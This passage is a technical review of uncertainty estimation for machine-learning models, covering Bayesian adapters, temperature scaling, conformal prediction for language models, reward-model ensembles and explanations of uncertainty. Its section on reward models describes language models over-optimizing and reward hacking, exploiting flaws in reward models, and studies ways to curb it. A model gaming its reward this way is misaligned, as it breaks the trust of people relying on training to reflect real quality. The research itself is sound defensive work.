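Temperature scaling is the obvious rival, since it fits one number and needs one pass. Yang and colleagues compared it with Laplace-LoRA after setting aside a fifth of the training data for calibration. These are averages of their results over six datasets:

| Method | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
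|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.180 | 1.42 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.064 | 0.60 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.048 | 0.57 |

A single divisor therefore achieved 88% of Laplace's reduction in ECE and 97% of its reduction in negative log-likelihood. However, Laplace can set its prior from the training data alone, which is an advantage when labelled examples are scarce.

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, also found that temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and TFB on OpenBookQA, using models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They argue that the usual tests are too easy to reveal differences between the methods. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, a current model was right 91.2% of the time before fine-tuning and 91.8% after, so the adapter learned almost nothing and left little uncertainty for a Bayesian method to estimate.

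In *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026), Sahin, Kaya and colleagues reran the benchmark's methods on two models with 4 billion weights each. One answered OpenBookQA questions, and the other answered yes/no questions about medical scans from the SLAKE dataset.

| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA ECE | SLAKE accuracy | SLAKE ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
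| Ordinary adapter | 91.4% | 0.070 | 89.2% | 0.103 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.4% | 0.031 | 89.2% | 0.036 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.3% | 0.066 | 89.4% | 0.098 |
| Ensemble of adapters | 91.6% | 0.058 | 90.0% | 0.084 |
| Laplace | 91.9% | 0.093 | 89.4% | 0.066 |
| BLoB | 90.8% | 0.028 | 88.9% | 0.021 |
| ScalaBL | 90.9% | 0.035 | 89.2% | 0.035 |
| TFB | 91.1% | 0.049 | 89.2% | 0.090 |
| RA-LMC | 92.1% | 0.030 | 90.6% | 0.051 |

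ScalaBL, developed by Samplawski and colleagues, needs only one random number per unit of rank in each layer. RA-LMC, proposed by Sahin and colleagues, adds noise to the training steps, as SGLD does, and keeps several of the resulting adapters. It also limits the effect of rare, very large gradient errors. Its proofs cover step sizes that are hard to set for a large model, so the experiments used a common optimizer instead.

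RA-LMC had the best accuracy and Brier score on both datasets, but the test sets contain only 500 and 355 questions, so one percentage point is five questions or fewer. Only BLoB beat temperature scaling on ECE on both datasets, and it lost a little accuracy.

In this benchmark, BLoB, TFB, ScalaBL, dropout and the ensemble average the outputs of ten passes through the whole model. The Laplace method avoids these repeated passes, but Samplawski and colleagues found that its memory use during prediction grew steeply with model size. Yang and colleagues had reported only 1% to 5% extra memory, but they measured it during fine-tuning.

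The case for Bayesian adapters is stronger when data are scarce. On Winogrande they had an advantage with small training sets, but the methods' results converged as the sets grew. Samplawski and colleagues also tested active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. The model had to match a plotted curve to its formula, and training started with ten labelled examples and added ten at a time. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace had better negative log-likelihoods than an ordinary adapter. Temperature scaling is less useful for active learning because it can't measure disagreement between models.

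### Recalibration after preference training

Temperature scaling works almost unchanged on multiple-choice questions, because the developer can treat the probabilities of the answer letters as a classifier's output. In free text, dividing the logits by the temperature changes which words the model is likely to write. A developer can avoid this by generating the text first and then rescaling only the confidence score.

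Preference training makes recalibration more necessary. It adjusts a language model toward answers that score well with a reward model, a network trained on human preferences, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps it near its starting point. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $r$ the reward, the best solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives two answers well-calibrated probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the first answer's reward is 1 higher than the second's and $\beta$ is 0.5, the first answer's probability rises to 0.945. People may well prefer that answer, but it hasn't become more likely to be true.

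OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on exam questions rose from 0.007 before preference training to 0.074 after it. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of a model that had become overconfident after preference training.

The formula suggests that one temperature is enough if rewards rise in proportion to the starting model's log-probabilities, because training then multiplies every difference in log-probability by the same factor. With a factor of 2.5, the 0.7 becomes 0.89, and a temperature of 2.5 restores it exactly. If the reward is also higher for a confident tone or a certain layout, the distortion differs from answer to answer and no single temperature can remove it. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature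 Scaling* (Xie et al., 2024) therefore predicts a separate temperature for each token, and reports better calibration than earlier methods.

### Conformal prediction without a list of classes

The conformal proof holds for text as well as images, but nobody can list every possible answer and test each one against the threshold.

One solution, from *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach and colleagues, 2023), is to build the set by sampling answers until a calibrated stopping rule indicates that the set is good enough, dropping duplicates and poor candidates along the way. The set is guaranteed to contain at least one acceptable answer at the chosen rate, but this is achievable only if the model sometimes produces one. If 15% of questions never get an acceptable answer within the sampling limit, no stopping rule can reach 90% coverage. Ou and colleagues list this method and two similar ones,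 ConU and LofreeCP, as working without access to a model's internal values.

A long answer may mix true and false statements, so a set of whole answers isn't much use. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove doubtful claims instead:

1. Split each calibration answer into separate claims and have people mark the false ones.
2. Give every claim a confidence score, for example by counting how many other sampled answers support it.
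3. Record the highest score of any false claim in each answer.
4. Take the conformal threshold of these recorded scores, and delete every claim in a new answer that doesn't exceed it.

Suppose an answer has true claims scoring 0.9 and 0.6 and false ones scoring 0.7 and 0.2. The recorded score is 0.7, the highest among the false claims, so a threshold that removes both false claims also removes the true claim at 0.6. With 99 calibration answers and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest recorded score. After filtering, at least 90% of new answers will contain no false claim, on average over questions like those in the calibration set.

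Mohri and Hashimoto reached correctness rates of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text. But an answer with every claim deleted counts as correct, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that an answer is useful. Coverage can also be too low on obscure topics and too high on easy ones, as with images.

People increasingly use language models to judge which of two answers is better. SCOPE, a 2026 method, accepts a judgment only if its uncertainty is below a threshold calibrated to limit the error rate among accepted judgments. Language-model judges often favour an answer because of its position, so it helps to ask in both orders and average the results. If a judge gives answer A a 0.8 probability of being better when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, and a person should probably make the judgment instead.

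*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduces KnowNo, which applies conformal prediction to a robot's plans. A language model proposes several next actions, each labeled with a letter, and the letters' probabilities determine which actions enter the prediction set. For example, a robot told to put the bowl in the microwave may see a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the set includes every action with a probability of at least 0.15, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 put both bowls in the set, so the robot asks which one to use. If the probabilities are 0.93 and 0.05, the set contains only one bowl, so the robot acts without asking.

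For multi-step plans, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest probability that a correct action receives at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan and errors don't add up across steps. The method guarantees a rate of task success only if people answer the robot's questions correctly and the robot can carry out the action it chooses.

All these guarantees no longer hold when the calibration examples stop resembling the new cases. This can happen with a new group of users, a rewritten prompt or a move to kitchens in another country. An update to the underlying model can also cause it by changing the scores, and developers who use the model through an online service may not know about the update. Mistakes in the calibration labels also matter, because the guarantee is about agreement with those labels.

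### Reward models as pessimistic critics

Preference training has the same weakness as offline reinforcement learning. Training pushes the language model toward answers that score highly, including those the reward model overrates, so real quality can fall while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimization.

Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, adapted the use of several critics from reinforcement learning to language models. They scored each answer with an ensemble of reward models and used either the lowest score or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five models give one answer scores of 2, 6, 5, 3 and 4, and all give another answer about 3. The first answer has the higher mean, 4 to 3. Subtracting its variance of 2 lowers its score to 2, so the second answer ranks higher.

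A larger reward model provided the measure of true quality. When a program sampled many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the pessimistic ensembles practically eliminated over-optimization and improved true quality by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced over-optimization, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared ensembles of reward models that shared a pretrained base with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately from different random seeds. The separately pretrained ensembles generalized better, which is direct evidence that sharing a base makes an ensemble less useful. But even these ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made similar errors. For example, if five models score a bad answer between 4.8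 and 5.2 when it deserves 2, taking the lowest score still gives it 4.8.

The two results are compatible. An ensemble removes errors that vary with the random seed. But human preference data can lead every member to the same mistake, such as treating longer answers as better, and correcting that takes different data. Coste and colleagues used a reward model as the judge, so their test could miss a mistake that the judge shared with the ensemble.

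Most developers can't pretrain a separate model for each ensemble member. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai et al., 2023) instead builds reward ensembles from adapters and adds a training term that makes the adapters differ more from one another. EDAC does something similar with critics. Because both methods force ensemble members to disagree, their disagreement isn't necessarily a sign of ignorance.

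### Choosing which answers people compare

Human comparisons are expensive, so it helps to choose pairs from which the reward model will learn something. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla et al., 2024) treated this choice as an exploration problem. The language model wrote many candidate answers to each prompt. The reward model was an epistemic neural network, in which each value of a random index selects one hypothesis.

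Their best method, double Thompson sampling, draws one hypothesis about what people prefer and picks the answer that scores highest under it, then keeps drawing until a hypothesis ranks a different answer first. When it is unclear whether people want a short answer or a thorough one, the resulting pair will often contain one of each. The method never picks answers that score poorly under every plausible hypothesis. It reached a given quality with far fewer comparisons than methods that ignored uncertainty. It also beat choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome, which can waste comparisons on two bad answers.

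Gleave and Irving had found that choosing data by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing at random. The results may differ because Gleave and Irving's ensemble members were too similar to give good uncertainty estimates, or because Dwaracherla and colleagues looked for good answers instead of trying to reduce error everywhere. Dwaracherla and colleagues also simulated the human raters with another reward model. Real people are less consistent, and their disagreements are noise that an exploring agent shouldn't seek out.

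### What transfers

| Method | What carries over | What does not | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Averaging adapters gives modest gains in accuracy and calibration | Independence, because members share a base and its errors | Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph; Sahin and colleagues. On images, Hofman and colleagues found a clear gain on very unfamiliar inputs |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Little | Most of the calibration gain | Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph; Sahin and colleagues |
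| Laplace approximation | Better calibration without extra labels | Consistency across datasets; low memory use in large models | Yang and colleagues; Samplawski and colleagues |
| Variational network | Good calibration, and help in choosing data when labels are few | Single-pass prediction; tests on long text are lacking | Wang, Shi and colleagues; Samplawski and colleagues |
| Noise added after training | Some calibration gain without retraining | A noise level that the data alone determine | Shi and colleagues |
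| Confidence as a detector of unfamiliar inputs | Little | A clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar | Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph |
| Temperature scaling | Most of the calibration gain on multiple-choice questions | One correction for every kind of answer after preference training | Yang and colleagues; Kadavath and colleagues |
| Conformal prediction | The guarantee, for claims, sampled sets, judgments and plans | A complete list of answers; validity after the data or the model change | Mohri and Hashimoto; Ren and colleagues |
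| Pessimistic critics | Less over-optimization of the reward | Protection against flaws that all reward models share | Coste and colleagues; Eisenstein and colleagues |
| Thompson sampling | Fewer comparisons for the same quality | Proof with real human raters | Dwaracherla and colleagues |

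## Explaining a model's uncertainty to people

A doctor who learns that a classifier is unsure about a scan will want to know why. Researchers have studied which part of the input makes the model unsure, what inside the model carries the uncertainty, and whether people make better decisions when they are told about it. Answering one of these questions well doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, a heat map may correctly mark the pixels that make the model unsure without improving the doctor's decision.

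Researchers also seldom have a true explanation to check against. A test set contains the correct class of every picture, so they can check whether confident answers are right more often. But it almost never records which pixels made a network unsure, so they have to test explanations against some substitute.

### The smallest change that removes the doubt

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduces counterfactual latent uncertainty explanations (CLUE), which explain a model's uncertainty about an input by looking for the smallest plausible change that would make the model confident. Following the gradient of the uncertainty pixel by pixel tends to produce a noisy image that has low uncertainty but isn't plausible, so CLUE instead searches among images that a variational autoencoder can generate. A variational autoencoder consists of an encoder network that compresses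 an image into a short code $z$ and a decoder network $\mu$ that turns a code back into an image.

1. Encode the uncertain image $x_0$ to get a starting code.
2. Decode the code and compute the classifier's uncertainty $H$ about the resulting image.
3. Add a penalty for the distance from the original:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = H\bigl(y \mid \mu(z)\bigr) + \lambda\, \lVert \mu(z) - x_0 \rVert_1$$

4. Adjust the code to lower this sum, and repeat from step 2, at most 35 times.
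5. Decode the final code and highlight the pixels that differ from the original.

Suppose a digit looks halfway between a 1 and a 7, and the model's prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. Erasing a faint top stroke lowers the entropy to 0.2 and changes the image by 3 units. Redrawing the digit as a perfect 7 lowers the entropy to 0.05 but changes the image by 12 units. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the entropy plus $\lambda$ times the change is 0.35 for erasing the stroke and 0.65 for redrawing the digit. CLUE chooses the smaller sum, so it erases the stroke and highlights it as the source of the uncertainty.

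CLUE's explanation depends on the autoencoder as well as the classifier. Antorán and colleagues found that encoding and decoding uncertain digits with a small autoencoder reduced the classifier's uncertainty, because the autoencoder couldn't reproduce their unusual details. CLUE then highlighted the details that were lost. A larger autoencoder reduced the problem. For an out-of-distribution input, CLUE returns the nearest familiar image, so with a cat-and-dog classifier it might return a dog as the explanation for a hyena.

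One image can also have several explanations, since making the digit a clear 7 would remove the doubt too. Starting the search from slightly different codes finds some of the alternatives. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) presents a search for a set of them within a fixed distance of the original code, and a method that summarizes a model's uncertainty across many inputs.

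Antorán and colleagues had no true explanations to compare against, so they fitted a second generative model to real data and drew artificial examples from it. This let them compute the real noise in each example and check whether CLUE's changes reduced that noise or only the classifier's estimate of it. They scored each method by combining the reduction in uncertainty with the size of the change, for five datasets and both kinds of uncertainty. CLUE was best in four of the ten comparisons and tied for best in one more. It led clearly on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, while a rival that masks individual features did better on law students' records, which have four features.

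They also ran a user study using records of law students and criminal defendants. Participants saw one case the model was uncertain about and one it was certain about, then predicted whether the model would be certain about a third. Ten graduate students in machine learning took each version of the survey and answered 18 questions.

| How the certain case was chosen | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
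| CLUE | 82.2% |
| By another person | 62.2% |
| At random | 61.7% |
| One step along the gradient | 52.8% |

CLUE's lead is large, and the gradient explanation did worse than a random example. But the participants were few and unusually expert, and their task was to predict the model's uncertainty, which someone could do well without making better decisions about a defendant.

### Dividing uncertainty among input features

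Feature attribution gives each part of an input a share of the credit for a prediction. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, use a framework from Bley and colleagues that applies it to uncertainty. The program computes a separate attribution for each ensemble member, then takes the variance of each feature's attribution across members. In this invented example, three networks judge whether a picture shows a dog:

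| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit to the ears | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Credit to the background | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.06 |
| Prediction for "dog" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The networks agree about the ears, and all their disagreement comes from the background. When two attributions vary in opposite directions, their changes can cancel, so that the networks make identical predictions. The method still marks both features as uncertain because it ignores how attributions vary together. Its mathematical justification also does not hold for explanation methods that rely on random sampling, such as common versions of LIME and SHAP.

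Schiller and colleagues test whether attributions have three properties that a true explanation should have. Blurring the highest-ranked pixels should quickly lower the uncertainty, rerunning the method with different random numbers should give the same result, and a deliberate increase in epistemic uncertainty should show up in the attributions. On handwritten digits and a table of wine measurements, gradient-based methods did better on the last two tests than methods that perturb the input. The methods still agreed little with one another, and Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough. The blurring test can also mislead, because a blurred patch can itself look unfamiliar and raise the uncertainty even if the method picked the right pixels.

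A few studies have used stronger checks. According to Schiller and colleagues, Iversen and colleagues added noise to chosen features of artificial data, so they knew where the uncertainty came from. Bley and colleagues used their attributions to find features that the training data underrepresented. Retraining on a fuller dataset reduced the uncertainty, and a successful repair like this is probably the most convincing evidence for a developer.

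Uncertainty also affects ordinary explanations of a model's predictions. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that epistemic uncertainty correlates strongly with how stable and faithful these explanations are. It uses this uncertainty to decide how much effort to put into explaining each prediction. Antorán and colleagues recommend explaining the prediction only when the model is confident, and explaining the uncertainty otherwise.

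### Which class is in doubt?

The epistemic part of the entropy decomposition is one number per image. It can be the same whether a model confuses two harmless diagnoses or a harmless one with a disease that threatens a patient's sight. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide it among the classes. If $\mu_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ over the ensemble members or posterior samples, and $\sigma_k^2$ its variance, the contribution of class $k$ is

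$$C_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{2\mu_k}$$

The contributions add up to approximately the usual epistemic uncertainty. The division by $\mu_k$ comes from the curvature of the entropy and gives more weight to variance in rare classes. Suppose "healthy" has an average probability of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and "severe disease" has an average of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance for "severe disease" is a quarter of the variance for "healthy", but its contribution is 0.021, compared with 0.008 for "healthy".

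Toure and Stephens tested the scores on 39,970 photographs of the retina, sorted into four grades of diabetic eye disease. Patients in the two highest grades need treatment. The system referred the images with the highest uncertainty to a doctor. The table shows how many of the remaining cases that needed treatment were wrongly graded as safe.

| Score used for referral | Missed when referring 20% | Average over all referral rates |
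|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 40.1% | 60.4% |
| Total epistemic uncertainty | 33.9% | 43.6% |
| Summed variance of the treatable grades | 40.9% | 65.0% |
| Larger $C_k$ of the two treatable grades | 30.2% | 28.5% |

Part of the gain comes from including information about which grades matter in the score, but the variance score also included this information and did badly. None of the ten scores compared was the plain predicted probability that a patient needs treatment. Clinics would try that first, so the results don't show that a clinic needs an epistemic score.

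The class profiles also need some interpretation. The network's total epistemic uncertainty was almost the same when it graded the most severe disease as healthy (0.024) as when it chose the second-highest grade (0.027). The profiles for these two errors differed, but neither pointed to the correct grade. In the first, the uncertainty was concentrated on the second-highest grade, and in the second, the uncertainty about "healthy" was raised.

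The ranking of scores changed with the method that produced the samples. With Monte Carlo dropout, the average share of missed cases was 41.9% for the larger $C_k$, 42.5% for total epistemic uncertainty, and 19.7% for a backup score that rises when probability shifts between a safe grade and a treatable one from one pass to the next. The approximation behind $C_k$ is also least reliable for the most severe cases, where it matters most. In Toure and Stephens's own check, it was dependable for only 63% of them.

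A per-class score meant to measure a model's ignorance can also reflect noise in the data. Toure and Stephens tested this by adding wrong labels to CIFAR-10. In a network trained from scratch with Bayesian weights, epistemic uncertainty (from ignorance) changed by less than 0.05% for every 1% change in aleatoric uncertainty (from noise). With a frozen pretrained network and a Bayesian last layer, it changed by between 0.7% and 2%. They attribute the difference to the frozen features, though the two networks also had different architectures.

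### Uncertainty about concepts

Pixels and class scores may mean little to a user who thinks in concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-readable concepts and then computes its answer from them alone. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) presents CREDENCE, a concept bottleneck model for text. For a restaurant review, its concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise.

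A frozen language model encodes the review, and five small output heads each predict the probability of every concept. If they give "service is good" probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.80, the model reports the interval from 0.55 to 0.80. The variance between heads is the epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric uncertainty comes from a separate output, trained on the annotators' labels, which predicts how unclear the text is about each concept. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the two cannot become the same quantity because they come from different parameters.

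The epistemic and aleatoric estimates use different parameters, but they could still rise together because all the outputs are computed from the same encoding of the text. As evidence that they are separate, epistemic uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the model's errors on restaurant reviews, while aleatoric uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the share of annotators who marked a concept "unknown". The best competing method reached 0.36 on the second measure, but CREDENCE was trained on the "unknown" labels and also scored 0.36 without them.

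The labels may not measure disagreement either. If a review never mentions noise, every annotator may agree on the label "unknown". The correlation was highest for noise, where 76% of the labels were "unknown", so the output may partly reflect which topics a review leaves out.

In the intervention test, Mukherjee and colleagues replaced the five most uncertain concepts with their true values and measured the accuracy gain in percentage points.

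| Dataset | Highest epistemic uncertainty | Highest aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | +2.1 | +19.1 |
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | +6.4 | +18.7 |
| Average | +4.3 | +18.9 |

The paper concludes that people should correct ambiguous concepts first, but its figures are weak evidence for this. The restaurant data have only four concepts, so correcting five would correct them all, and both columns should match. On film reviews, the models were already right about 90% of the time, so a gain of 19 points would take them past 100%. The paper names random correction as a third strategy but gives no result for it.

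CREDENCE also sorts reviews by how they should be handled. Reviews with low uncertainty of both kinds go through automatically, and the model was right on 78.8% of these. Reviews where only aleatoric uncertainty is high go to a person, even though the model was right on 85.7% of them. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that people may legitimately disagree about such reviews even when the model matches the majority. Accuracy was lowest, at 56.6%, for reviews where only epistemic uncertainty is high, which fits their advice to collect more training data for this group.

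### Signals inside language models

A language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers pass along, may carry signs of uncertainty before the model writes a word. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect these signs. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen and colleagues (2024) computed semantic entropy from sampled answers to many questions, then trained a linear probe to predict from one hidden state whether that entropy was high or low. The trained probe needs no extra samples, which saves most of the computation. Like semantic entropy, though, it can't detect mistakes that the model repeats in every sample.

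These probes generalized better to new sets of questions than probes trained directly to predict whether an answer was right. Orgad and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that error-detecting probes failed to generalize across datasets, and concluded that models have no single internal signal of truth. A developer who uses a probe on a new topic should therefore test it on labelled answers from that topic.

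*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) looked for more specific signals using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features that are each active on few inputs. Some features were active for athletes, films, cities and songs that the model could recall facts about, and others for unfamiliar ones. Changing these features could make the model refuse questions about familiar people or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that the features influence the answer.

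A language model can recognize a name but lack the fact it is asked for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write. They suggest that features for a familiar name suppressed the model's default tendency to decline to answer.

### Do people decide better?

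*Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging* (Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that outlines meningiomas, a common type of brain tumour. The study used 1,655 MRI scans from 788 patients, and the system combines five evidential networks. It shows where the outline is doubtful and gives a 95% interval for the tumour's volume. To calculate the interval, it samples the tumour probability of each voxel (a small cube of the scan) 1,000 times. The lower bound counts only voxels whose probability is above one half even at the low end of the samples, and the upper bound also counts voxels that reach one half at the high end.

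A doctor could use such intervals to tell real growth from measurement error. On 68 test scans from the same hospital, the 95% intervals from an ensemble of mixed architectures contained the true volume 93% of the time. For 353 patients at a new hospital, Duke University, coverage fell to 72.8%, perhaps partly because the images were prepared differently. Coverage with Monte Carlo dropout fell from between 66% and 72% to about 20%.

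The study offers little evidence about how experts respond. Guennoun and colleagues did not test whether doctors made better decisions with the intervals, leaving that to future work. The uncertain regions looked reasonable, often lying where the tumour met blood vessels that appear equally bright. Intervals tended to be wider for scans that a neuroradiologist rated difficult, but the difference wasn't significant. The researchers expect a single interval to be more practical in a clinic than separate maps of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

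Controlled experiments on other tasks have had mixed results. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a study in which 272 participants received information about an AI system's performance in one of five ways. Stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions. Overall accuracy, like the "constant" classifier's confidence, is the same figure for every answer, so people can't use it to decide which answers to check.

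Showing people the model's confidence in each case isn't always enough either, because they can correct a doubtful answer only if they have information the model lacks. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing confidence helped people trust the model more when it was likely to be right, but did not make their final decisions more accurate.

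The way a language model words its doubt can affect how readily people accept its answers. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people medical questions with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

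*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) reports a randomized trial in which people were more accurate with conformal prediction sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. A conformal set is larger when the case is harder, so its size, unlike that of a fixed-size set, indicates how hard the case is.

Wang reports that people made better decisions when they saw how the system had performed on similar past cases. A doctor might learn, for example, that it was right on 12 of the 20 most similar scans. This helped most when the AI was confident but wrong. The display did not explain the system's reasoning, and participants did not report understanding the system any better. The method needs a good measure of similarity. If it relies on the network's own features, feature collapse could cause it to match a hyena with past pictures of dogs.
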